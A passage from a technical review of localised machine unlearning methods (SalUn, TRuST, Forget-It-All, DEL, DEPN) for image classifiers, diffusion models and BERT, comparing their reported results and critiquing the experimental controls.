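| Influence unlearning | 4.06 → 3.57 | 5.36 → 4.94 |

The figure of 6.65 comes from the paper's main results. The paper's table comparing masked and unmasked updates lists 4.95 instead, because the row with that figure repeats the accuracies from the 10% experiment.

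The mask reduced the gap to the retrained model in every case, and random labelling with the mask beat all seven competing methods. It took under three minutes, against 43 for retraining without 10% of the data. Most of its advantage over unmasked random labelling was in the results of the membership inference attack. The attack classified 37.4% of the forget-set images as absent from the training data without the mask and 14.4% with it, compared with 12.9% after retraining. The mask brought the error rate on the forget set hardly any closer to the retrained model's 5.2%. The rate was 7.6% without the mask and 2.9% with it.

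Some of the improvement may come from other training settings. Fine-tuning on the retain set left an error rate of only 0.6% on the forget set. Adding the mask raised this to 5.3% but lowered test accuracy from 94.1% to 89.9%. Freezing half of a model would normally make it change less. But Fan and colleagues searched for a learning rate separately for each method, and also for the size of SalUn's mask, so the masked model may have been trained more aggressively.

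SalUn also has a version with no mask. It lets every weight change but adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta - \theta_o\rVert_1$, the total size of the changes, which favours leaving many weights where they were. On ResNet18, this version did worse than the mask when forgetting 10% of the data, with a gap of 2.19. On VGG-16 it did better, with a gap of 0.94 against the mask's 1.29, and it stayed ahead when the forget set grew to 20%, 30% and 40%.

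The best mask size depends on the task. Freezing more weights led to too little forgetting, and freezing fewer led to too much. Fan and colleagues found that larger forget sets required freezing more of the model. They compared the gradient mask with a random one only on an image generator, using only sample pictures. Other researchers have since made the comparison on classifiers.

### From classifiers to image generators

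A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$, guided by a prompt $c$. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction, and SalUn uses the gradient of the same error on pictures of the unwanted concept as its score. It then trains the selected weights with

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) \rVert^2 + \beta L_r$$

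where $c'$ is a substitute prompt and $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The first term makes the model treat the unwanted prompt like the substitute.

Image generators were a harder test than classifiers. When Fan and colleagues tried to stop a small diffusion model from drawing aeroplanes, gradient ascent and unmasked random labelling ruined the other classes, while a model fine-tuned on the retain set still drew aeroplanes. After SalUn, a classifier labelled none of the pictures generated for "airplane" as aeroplanes. Image quality was close to that of a retrained model. SalUn's Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, was 11.2, and the retrained model's was 11.7 (lower is better). In the paper's sample pictures, a random mask produced noise for some aeroplane prompts and worse pictures of other classes.

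The researchers then removed ten object classes, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. On average, 99.8% of SalUn's pictures did not show the unwanted class, compared with 99.4% for Erased Stable Diffusion, the strongest competing method. SalUn's average FID was also slightly better, at 1.22 against 1.49. To remove nudity, they used 800 generated pictures of nude people as the forget set and 800 of clothed people as the retain set, with "a photo of a person wearing clothes" as the substitute. On I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, SalUn's model generated the fewest images flagged by a nudity detector.

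These experiments did not include a relearning test, and later measurements of nudity removal were less favourable. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) applied SalUn to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it raised FID on harmless prompts by 27 points. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack, which uses the model's gradients to search for a prompt that brings back the concept, still succeeded 32% of the time.

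### Scoring weights by the match between picture and prompt

Mansi and colleagues argue that SalUn's score has too little to do with the concept, because an error in predicted noise can arise for many reasons. Their method, TRuST, generates a picture from the unwanted prompt and measures how well the two match with CLIP, a model trained to pair images with text. A weight's score is the magnitude of the gradient of that match. TRuST scores only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and selects weights whose score exceeds

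$$\gamma = \mu + 2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It also recomputes the mask after every training step, because the highest-scoring weights change as the model changes.

The share of weights that TRuST changes is unclear. Mansi and colleagues define a "concept neuron" as a single parameter and report 15 of them at this threshold of two standard deviations, 34 at one and 7 at three. But if the gradients were normally distributed, the threshold would select about 4.5% of the millions of weights in the cross-attention layers, so the counts probably refer to larger units, such as attention heads.

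TRuST offers two objectives, each with an added loss that preserves other concepts. The first penalises the number of selected neurons. This number changes in jumps, so the optimiser needs a smooth substitute for it. The second lowers the sensitivity of the predicted noise to the weights. The table gives the nudity results for the first objective. The attack rows show the percentage of prompts that produced flagged pictures, and the CLIP score measures how well pictures match harmless prompts.

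| Measure | Original model | SalUn | TRuST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I2P prompts | 17.9 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Ring-A-Bell attack | 83.5 | 20.8 | 0.83 |
| MMA-Diffusion attack | 96.8 | 26.4 | 6.2 |
| P4D attack | 98.9 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 79.7 | 32.0 | 1.2 |
| Increase in FID | 0 | 27.3 | 0.016 |
| CLIP score | 31.3 | 26.2 | 30.95 |

In a separate test in the same paper, TRuST's rates are higher, at 0.8% for I2P and 4.9% for UnlearnDiffAtk, but still well below SalUn's.

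Mansi and colleagues tested the effect of recomputing the mask by adding that step to SalUn. The modified SalUn did less damage to other concepts and needed 900 training steps instead of 1,300, but the repeated scoring increased the running time from two hours to six. TRuST needed 60 or 100 steps, depending on the objective, and took under 45 minutes. It differs from the modified SalUn in both its score and its objective, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes. The runs also didn't include a random mask of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the choice of weights.

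Setting the selected neurons' activations to zero, without any training, gives more direct evidence of where a concept is stored. Doing this to the 23 neurons selected for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also degraded unrelated pictures. Doing it to the 14 neurons for "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs. Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about a concrete object is spread across the network. TRuST may therefore work by changing how the cross-attention layers respond to a word, while leaving much of the model's information about the object in place.

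They also tested whether nudity returned after further training. Thirty steps on 349 real nude photographs raised the share of flagged pictures from 0.27% to 0.38%. This is encouraging, but thirty steps is little training, and without the same test on another unlearned model, we can't tell whether it was enough to restore any model's ability to generate nudity.

### Comparing prompts with and without the concept

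Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, dispense with gradients and training. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer, they record the input's activations $X_j$ and the output's activations $Y_i$ while the model draws a picture. They then compute

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert \cdot |\cos(X_j, Y_i)|$$

The score is high when a large weight carries a strong signal that lines up with the output. A weight that helps to draw everything would also score highly, so Deng and colleagues compare prompts with the concept ("a golf ball on the table") and without it ("a table"):

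$$S_{ij} = \max(0,\; \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the averages of $U_{ij}$ over pictures with and without the concept, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation over pictures without it. If the averages are 5 and 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the weight scores 1.5. If the standard deviation is 2.5, the weight scores zero, because the difference could be ordinary variation. SalUn makes no such comparison with other content.

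The method combines the scores across denoising steps and selects weights that rank in the top few per cent both for their output and for their layer. To remove several concepts at once, it merges their masks but excludes any weight selected for at least 60% of the concepts (80% for artistic styles), on the assumption that such a weight has a general function. It then sets the remaining selected weights to zero. This changes under 0.3% of the model's weights and takes about 11 seconds per concept.

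Deng and colleagues used Forget-It-All and SalUn to remove ten object classes at once from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A classifier recognised the requested object in 90.3% of the original model's pictures, 1.9% after Forget-It-All and 23.2% after SalUn. SalUn's failures were concentrated in a few classes. It removed churches almost completely, but the classifier still recognised 92% of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 31.4 to 29.6 for Forget-It-All and 29.9 for SalUn. When each method removed only five of the classes, recognition of the other five was 76.7% for Forget-It-All, about 18 points lower than in the original model, and 77.4% for SalUn.

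For nudity, Forget-It-All reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 743 to 32, with almost no change in FID. It was less effective against UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded 61.7% of the time, although this was the lowest rate among the six methods compared. The attack changes only the prompt and not the weights, so the model must still have been able to generate nudity, which means the method suppressed the concept rather than erasing it.

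The 1.9% result came from zeroing weights in the second matrix of each feed-forward block. When Deng and colleagues instead zeroed weights in the cross-attention layers, the classifier still recognised 39% or 73% of the objects, depending on the matrix. TRuST gets good results by training those same layers, but zeroing its neurons did not remove dogs, so the best layers to edit seem to depend on the kind of edit.

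A score can also control how strongly to edit each part of the model, without a cut-off. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each output channel of the cross-attention layers by its mutual information with the concept, which measures how much knowing whether the channel is active helps predict whether the prompt contains the concept. The method calculates the new weights directly, using the scores to scale the edits, and can remove 50 concepts in two minutes.

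### Repeated removal requests

Removal requests usually arrive one at a time, so each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have changed. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) removed 12 artistic styles or 12 objects in sequence from a version of Stable Diffusion. They tested two existing methods, Concept Ablation and SculpMem, which uses a mask that it updates during training. Both methods handled the first request well. After several more, the removed concepts stayed removed, but the models lost the ability to draw unrelated things. By the twelfth request, the images produced after Concept Ablation were no longer meaningful.

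The weights had moved steadily further from their original values. Removing all the concepts together caused much less movement and preserved other abilities better, but it meant starting over with every request. To explain the link between movement and damage, Lee and colleagues bound the change in the retain loss $L_r$ by

$$\lvert \Delta L_r \rvert \le \lVert \nabla L_r \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert H \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2$$

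where $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Small changes keep the damage small, while larger ones allow it to grow with the square of the distance.

Selective fine-tuning limits how much the model's weights change by updating only those most important to the current target. This protection can weaken over a series of unlearning requests because each request has its own mask. If each mask covered an independently chosen 10% of the weights, 12 requests would alter $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%, of the model. With masks as large as SalUn's default, they would alter almost every weight. Masks that overlap heavily would leave more of the model untouched but concentrate the changes in fewer weights.

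Lee and colleagues tested selective fine-tuning, a penalty on the size of each update, and the merging of separately unlearned models. These remedies reduced how far the weights moved and helped the models keep concepts of a different kind from the targets, such as objects after styles were removed. Other styles still degraded, and the damage was greater the more closely a retained concept resembled a removed one in the model's text representation. To protect similar concepts, Lee and colleagues restricted each update to directions at right angles to those concepts' representations. This preserved related styles and objects much better, and combining it with the other remedies improved the results further.

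SalUn handled repeated unlearning requests on a smaller problem. Fan and colleagues used it to make a classifier forget 10% of CIFAR-10 five times in a row, and the average gap from a retrained classifier rose only from 1.44 to 1.75 points. But each round included training on the retained images, which can repair damage from the previous round. The developer of a large image generator may only be able to do this with a small sample of the original training data.

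## Two tests of weight selection in image classifiers

Two papers compared chosen weights with random ones in image classifiers and reached opposite conclusions. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh et al., 2024) found that a good choice of weights brings the model much closer to one retrained without the forget set than a random choice does. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo et al., 2026) found that SalUn's choice was no better than a random one at removing a class from a network's internal features.

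### Resetting whole channels

Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), the method of Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, resets part of the network to random starting values and retrains that part without the forget set. The idea comes from research on memorisation. A model has memorised an example if it gets the label right only when that example was in the training data. Maini, Mozer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the memorisation of each example depends on a few channels scattered across all the layers, whereas some earlier researchers had traced memorisation to the last layers. A channel is the group of weights that computes one output feature of a convolutional layer.

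DEL scores weight $j$ by

$$s_j = |\theta_j \, g_j|$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the forget loss. SalUn uses $|g_j|$ alone. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about $-\theta_j g_j$, so DEL's score estimates the effect of removing the weight altogether. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 1 scores 0.5. SalUn would rank them the other way round. As in SalUn, gradients of opposite sign cancel.

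A channel's score is the average of its $h$ highest-scoring weights. DEL selects the highest-scoring channels until they contain a set share of all weights, such as 30%. It resets these channels, then trains only them and the final classifier layer on the retain set. The forgetting comes from the reset, since the training does not push the model to get the forget set wrong.

Scores for single weights are noisy, and Torkzadehmahani and colleagues expected grouping weights to smooth out the errors. They tested this on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, with half of the bird and dog pictures as the forget set and a budget of 15%. The table gives the difference in accuracy from a retrained model, in percentage points. A positive number in the forget column means too little forgetting.

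| Score | Unit | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient | Single weight | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| Gradient | Channel | +12.3 | −1.6 |
| Weight × gradient | Single weight | −15.1 | −11.6 |
| Weight × gradient | Channel | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| Weight size only | Single weight | −15.5 | −10.8 |
| Weight size only | Channel | −6.0 | −5.6 |

Each change to SalUn's selection made forgetting worse on its own, and only the two together brought it close to the retrained model. For single weights, multiplying weight size by the gradient gave almost the same result as using weight size alone, so the gradient contributed very little. It contributed more for channels, but the advantage depended on the forget set. When the forget set was a random 10% of all the images, channels chosen by weight size came within 1.3 points of the retrained model's forget-set accuracy, and DEL's channels came within 0.7.

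### Equal budgets and a random control

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues then applied the same reset and fine-tuning to weights chosen in other ways, at a range of budgets. Resetting the deepest layers preserved test accuracy but left the model too good at recognising the forget set. Resetting the shallowest layers produced more forgetting and more damage. Choosing weights by SalUn's scores worked about as well for forgetting as resetting the shallowest layers, and did less damage. The channel search from the 2023 memorisation study selected too few weights for the model to forget enough. DEL's results came close to those of the retrained model at several budgets.

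They also compared DEL at a 30% budget with methods that update every weight. Each cell below gives forget-set accuracy, then test accuracy, again relative to retraining. The "sparse" method fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on weight size. SalUn's scores select the weights for random labelling on CIFAR-10 and for a reset on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, birds and dogs | CIFAR-10, random images | ImageNet-100, random images |
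|---|---|---|---|
| DEL | −0.4 / −2.2 | −1.0 / −1.9 | −0.8 / −5.2 |
| SalUn's scores | +2.8 / −4.6 | +3.8 / −4.3 | −1.4 / −6.1 |
| Sparse fine-tuning, all weights | +1.5 / −2.1 | −1.8 / −0.6 | +5.6 / −1.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning, all weights | +5.6 / +1.6 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +7.0 / −0.5 |

DEL came closest to matching the retrained model's forgetting in all three columns. But on ImageNet-100 it lost five points of test accuracy even though it edited only 30% of the weights, while the two methods that changed every weight lost about one point or less.

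As a control, the researchers drew a random mask for each selection method, with as many weights or channels in each layer as the method had selected. They used the bird and dog pictures and a budget of 16%. The table shows how far forget-set accuracy stayed above the retrained model's.

| Selection method | Chosen | Random, same layer counts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Channel search from 2023 | 13.3 | 18.6 |
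| SalUn's gradients | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| DEL | 2.9 | 8.6 |

Choosing within layers gained every method five or six points but lowered test accuracy by about one point. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that localised unlearning succeeds because it finds the critical weights. In their control, however, random channels in DEL's proportions did about as well as the weights SalUn chose. The two sets of random channels, in the first and last rows, scored ten points apart, and they differ mainly in how many channels came from each layer. How a method divides its channels among the layers may therefore also contribute to its success, perhaps more than which channels it picks within them.

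### Subtracting importance to the retain set

DEL's score does not use the retain set. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) kept DEL's channels, reset and 30% budget but also computed the score on the retain set. They tried different combinations of the two scores to forget 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. To check for unintended damage, they matched each forgotten image to the nearest retained image of the same class, which gave 4,575 "similar" images.

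| Score | Forget set | Test set | Similar retained images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forget only (DEL) | −2.7 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Forget minus retain | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.04 |
| Forget divided by retain | +3.9 | +1.2 | −0.02 |

These figures are again relative to retraining, and the retain scores come from a sample of 5,000 images. Subtraction gave the best balance. Division left the model recognising too much of the forget set, probably because it tends to select channels that matter little to either set, like weight C in the three-weight example.

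The evidence on similar images is weaker. The improvement from −0.31 to −0.04 is about 12 pictures, and the experiment used only one fixed split of the data. The forget-only method also lost fewer points on the similar images than on the whole retain set, where it lost 0.49. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues did not test a random mask, so subtraction may have helped by moving the budget to different layers.

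### Random masks when the target is a class

Habbati and colleagues tested SalUn's mask on ResNet18 by removing one class at a time from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared it with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. All three conditions used SalUn's objective and the same learning rate and number of epochs. By default, half the weights could change. They repeated the experiment for ten classes in each dataset, with three random seeds.

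Their main measure, prototype recovery, comes from Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*. It tests whether pictures of the forgotten class still sit close together in the network's last hidden layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations there for picture $x$, the prototype of class $c$ is the average over a few examples:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi(x_i)$$

The tester then assigns new pictures to the class with the nearest prototype. Ha and colleagues turned this into an attack by writing the prototype back into the model's output layer. The attack restored forgotten classes from a handful of pictures, sometimes just one, where an epoch of fine-tuning on a few pictures mostly failed.

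Habbati and colleagues used five pictures per prototype. The table gives the percentage of the forgotten class that they recovered.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

All three unlearned CIFAR-10 models had 0% accuracy on the class, yet the class was almost as easy to recover as before. A statistical test confirmed that the three recovery rates were within five percentage points of each other. On three classes, the researchers also tried letting 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights change. SalUn's mask had no consistent advantage at any size.

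The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence against weight selection than it looks, because recovery hardly moved from its starting value under any mask, leaving no effect for a better choice of weights to increase. On CIFAR-100 recovery did fall, but results varied too much between classes to establish that the three conditions were equivalent. Habbati and colleagues estimate that establishing this would take about 40 classes. For CIFAR-100 they rely on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's features, whose results differed by at most 0.6 points between conditions. Like recovery on CIFAR-10, however, the probe's results stayed at about their original level after unlearning.

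Another problem is that the code almost certainly gave each forgotten class a single wrong label, when the wrong labels should have been random. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the network classified most aeroplanes as automobiles, most automobiles as birds, most birds as cats, and so on through the alphabetical list of classes, with trucks classified as aeroplanes. Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the features, but on CIFAR-100, too, the most common prediction was often the next class in the list, such as pickup truck for pears and telephone for tanks. A network can learn a single wrong label by renaming the whole class, so training doesn't push it to scatter the class's pictures in its features.

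### Is the gradient really concentrated?

To explain why the masks made no difference, Habbati and colleagues measured where the gradient of the forget loss was largest before any mask was applied. The last two of the network's four blocks, together with the output layer, accounted for about 92% of the total squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. If nearly all of the update falls in a few layers, any large mask will change the same region, so the choice of mask will have little effect.

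The paper's counts undermine this explanation. The late layers contain about 94% of the network's weights, so a random mask also lands mostly there. A 92% share is roughly what an even spread would produce, and an 81% share means the average squared gradient was larger in the early layers. The gradient of SalUn's training objective was more concentrated in the late layers on CIFAR-10, at about 99%, but their share was only 89% on CIFAR-100.

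Habbati and colleagues also froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the remaining quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%, so editing the late layers was not necessary to stop the model from predicting that class. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was 59%, against 25.5% with SalUn's mask. Linear probe results for the class were similar in both cases. The choice of layers therefore had a large effect on prototype recovery, although the choice between SalUn's mask and a random one did not.

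Their other explanation is that SalUn's masks are not specific to a class. They measured the overlap $J$ between masks for two different classes, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Two random masks that each cover a share $r$ of the weights have an expected overlap of

$$J_0 = \frac{r^2}{2r - r^2} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

or 1/3 when each covers half. The "specificity index" is $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$. SalUn's masks for different CIFAR-10 classes had an overlap of 0.397, which gives an index of 0.096. Across both datasets and all the seeds, the index ranged from 0.09 to 0.11.

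Habbati and colleagues read these low values as weak specificity, but the index rises when masks for different classes are more alike. An overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance. Masks computed from the same pictures with scrambled labels shared about 81%. The masks therefore depended heavily on the pictures used to compute them, but this doesn't show that they mark the weights that store the class. The overlap with a mask computed on the retain set was also near chance, so these networks were far from the exact minimum of the training loss, where the forget and retain rankings would coincide.

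A mask based on the diagonal Fisher information produced the same recovery rates and shared 91% of its weights with SalUn's on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. This confirmation is less independent than it seems, because the code averaged the gradients in each batch before squaring them, which brings the Fisher ranking closer to SalUn's. The published code for Selective Synaptic Dampening also averages first.

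### Why the results can both hold

Both studies compared selecting weights by SalUn's scores with selecting them at random. The scores helped by five points when the edit reset 16% of the weights, but made no measurable difference when the edit trained half of the weights on wrong labels.

The type of edit probably explains much of this. A reset destroys whatever the selected weights contained, so the selection determines what the model loses. Training toward a wrong label can succeed by changing almost any large group of weights, as the experiment with frozen late layers showed. The results of Torkzadehmahani and colleagues fit this explanation. When they used random labelling on CIFAR-10, forget-set accuracy ended within four points of the retrained model's, whether they used no mask or any of three very different masks. With resets at the 16% budget, the gap ranged from 3 to 13 points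 depending on the mask. The comparison is loose because they tuned each method separately and the random-labelling masks had different sizes.

Fan and colleagues reported a benefit from SalUn's mask when forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on the class was 10.7% after random labelling alone and 0.1% with the mask. In the later experiments, accuracy reached zero with or without the mask, so the benefit seems to depend on the training settings.

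The two studies also tested different kinds of forgetting. A model that forgets half of its bird pictures should still recognise birds; it only has to lose what it memorised about particular images. Forgetting a class means losing features that thousands of pictures helped to form, and these may be spread much more widely. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues measured only the model's outputs, so DEL may also leave the information in the hidden layers. Testing this would require resetting DEL's channels and, for comparison, random channels to remove a whole class, then measuring prototype recovery, which neither group did.

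## Privacy neurons: finding what to erase with integrated gradients

Squared gradients, gradient magnitudes and weight-times-gradient scores are all computed at a model's current weights, where they can be close to zero for examples the model has learned well. Integrated gradients is meant to avoid this by adding up gradients as an input, neuron or weight changes from a baseline to its actual value. Researchers have used it to look for the neurons in language models that hold facts, phone numbers and memorised passages.

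### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to explain which parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, led to a network's prediction. They illustrate the problem with a function equal to $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives $a$ no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Adding up the gradient from 0 to 2 gives the full contribution:

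$$\int_0^2 f'(a)\, da = \int_0^1 1\, da + \int_1^2 0\, da = 1$$

For a network $F$ with many inputs, the path runs in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. They therefore divide the whole change in output among the inputs.

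The baseline stands for the absence of whatever the score is meant to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for text, and they advise checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero. The choice of baseline can completely change the score. In the example above, the score for $a$ would be 0 with a baseline of 1.5, because the function is flat from there to 2.

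In practice, a sum of $m$ steps replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \tfrac{j}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

For $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 2$, one step gives 0, three give 0.67, five give 0.8 and 21 give 0.95. Each step needs its own gradient calculation, whereas an ordinary gradient needs only one in total. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of steps at 20 to 300.

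They also prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of scores and the path in advance. Other reasonable rules give different answers. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while a rule that averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective".

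### From inputs to neurons and weights

*Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated gradients to score the words in a model's answers and decide which to mask in new training data. This guides unlearning without scoring any part of the model. Choosing what to edit inside the model requires an integration path through its neurons or weights.

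*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), by Dai and colleagues, introduced a score for single neurons in the feed-forward layers. Take a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is", and let $P(a_i)$ be the probability of the correct answer when neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$. If its normal activation on this prompt is $\bar a_i$, its score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha = P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$$

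The second equality follows from completeness, since only one neuron's activation changes. The exact score is therefore the drop in the model's output probability when that neuron is switched off, which one could also measure directly. Dai and colleagues select the neurons whose scores exceed a threshold.

Varying one neuron's activation at a time misses neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose the output is $\min(a_1 + a_2, 1)$ and both activations are 1. Switching off either neuron leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, although switching off both would reduce the output to 0. If the path instead raises both activations together from 0 to 1, the output grows until each reaches 0.5, and each neuron scores 0.5.

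The same integral works for a weight. Along a path from zero to its actual value $\theta$, the score for a loss $L$ is

$$\int_0^{\theta} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{\theta}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|_{w = j\theta/m}$$

With $m = 1$, the sum has a single term, evaluated at $\theta$ itself, and the score becomes

$$\theta \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

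This is weight times gradient, and Deletion by Example Localization uses its magnitude for image classifiers. For a neuron, one step likewise gives activation times gradient.

Approximating the integral with one step brings back the original problem, because it takes the gradient only at the end of the path, where the function may be flat. Suppose the probability of a memorised answer is $1/(1 + e^{-a})$ and $a = 6$, so the model is 99.75% confident. The one-step estimate, activation times gradient, is 0.015, while the full integral from zero is 0.498, about 34 times as large. But if confidence shrinks every neuron's gradient by the same factor, the ranking and the top k stay the same. Using more steps changes which neurons are selected only when some are on a flatter part of their curve than others.

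### DEPN: switching off neurons that leak private data

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used the neuron score to stop a model from revealing personal data. They fine-tuned BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words instead of writing text from left to right. The training data was more than 500,000 emails from 158 people at the energy company Enron, which US regulators made public during an investigation. They then tried to remove 20 phone numbers, 20 names and 100 randomly chosen sentences from the model.

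Dai and colleagues' score applies to an answer of one token, but a phone number has several. The probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_t$, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The version Wu and colleagues compute is

$$\mathrm{Att}(i) = \frac{\bar a_i}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{t} \frac{\partial \log P\left(y_t \mid X, \tfrac{j}{m}\bar a_i\right)}{\partial a_i}$$

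where $X$ is the surrounding text and $m = 20$. With enough steps, this is the fall in the log-probability of the private text when neuron $i$ alone is off.

When there are several private texts, DEPN uses the scores from each text to select neurons, then sets the activations of the most frequently selected neurons to zero. This removes those neurons' value vectors from the layer's output on every input, including harmless ones. For the phone numbers, Wu and colleagues switched off 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the 36,864 in BERT's feed-forward layers.

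They measured leakage of phone numbers by "exposure". If someone ranked all possible numbers by the probability the model gives them, exposure would be

$$\log_2(\text{possible numbers}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true number})$$

A one-point increase means the true number has moved up to half its previous rank. For whole sentences, the measure is perplexity, which should rise as the model forgets them. The table includes a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients during training to limit memorisation.

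| Model | Phone number exposure | Perplexity, private sentences | Perplexity, other emails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 10.05 | 25.23 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | 15.74 | 2.30 | 3.07 |
| After DEPN | 9.78 | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 8.82 | 5.43 |

DEPN hardly affected the model's performance on other emails and, for the phone numbers, took 2.4% of the time needed for fine-tuning. The six-point fall in exposure means that the true numbers ranked about 60 times lower than before. They still ranked almost 300 times higher than in a model that had never seen the emails, so most of the excess exposure remained. The results for names are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues report mean reciprocal ranks of 1.21 before the edit and 1.15 after it, and a mean reciprocal rank cannot exceed 1.

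They also compared three ways of choosing the 200 neurons. Exposure started at 15.54 in this test.

| Neurons switched off | Exposure | Perplexity, other emails |
|---|---:|---:|
| DEPN's choice | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| Single-token knowledge-neuron score | 10.75 | 3.10 |
| Random choice | 12.48 | 3.07 |

Choosing neurons by score helped, but erasing random neurons produced more than half of the reduction without measurably worsening perplexity. This may be because an exact phone number is easy to disrupt. Without this control, a reader might attribute the full six points to accurate localisation. Wu and colleagues do not report how much the result varied between random selections of neurons.

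The edit's effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one test, the phone numbers had all followed the words "Contact me at" in the training emails, and with that prompt DEPN reduced exposure from 12.5 to 9.8. With "You can call me at", exposure fell only from 13.0 to 12.8. Wu and colleagues describe the method as robust because exposure fell for all six prompts they tried, but someone who rephrased the request this way would have found the numbers almost as exposed as before. The edit seems to have made the numbers harder to extract with the original wording while leaving the knowledge largely in place.

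DEPN worked better on larger models, cutting exposure by 34% in a small version of BERT and by 58% in a large one. It worked poorly on long lists of private data. For 1,000 phone numbers, switching off 2,000 neurons lowered average exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity on other emails rose to 3.81.

Researchers still use DEPN as a comparison method. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) evaluates it alongside WAGLE, which scores individual weights in language models by combining gradients of the forget and retain losses.

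### SIMU: training the selected neurons

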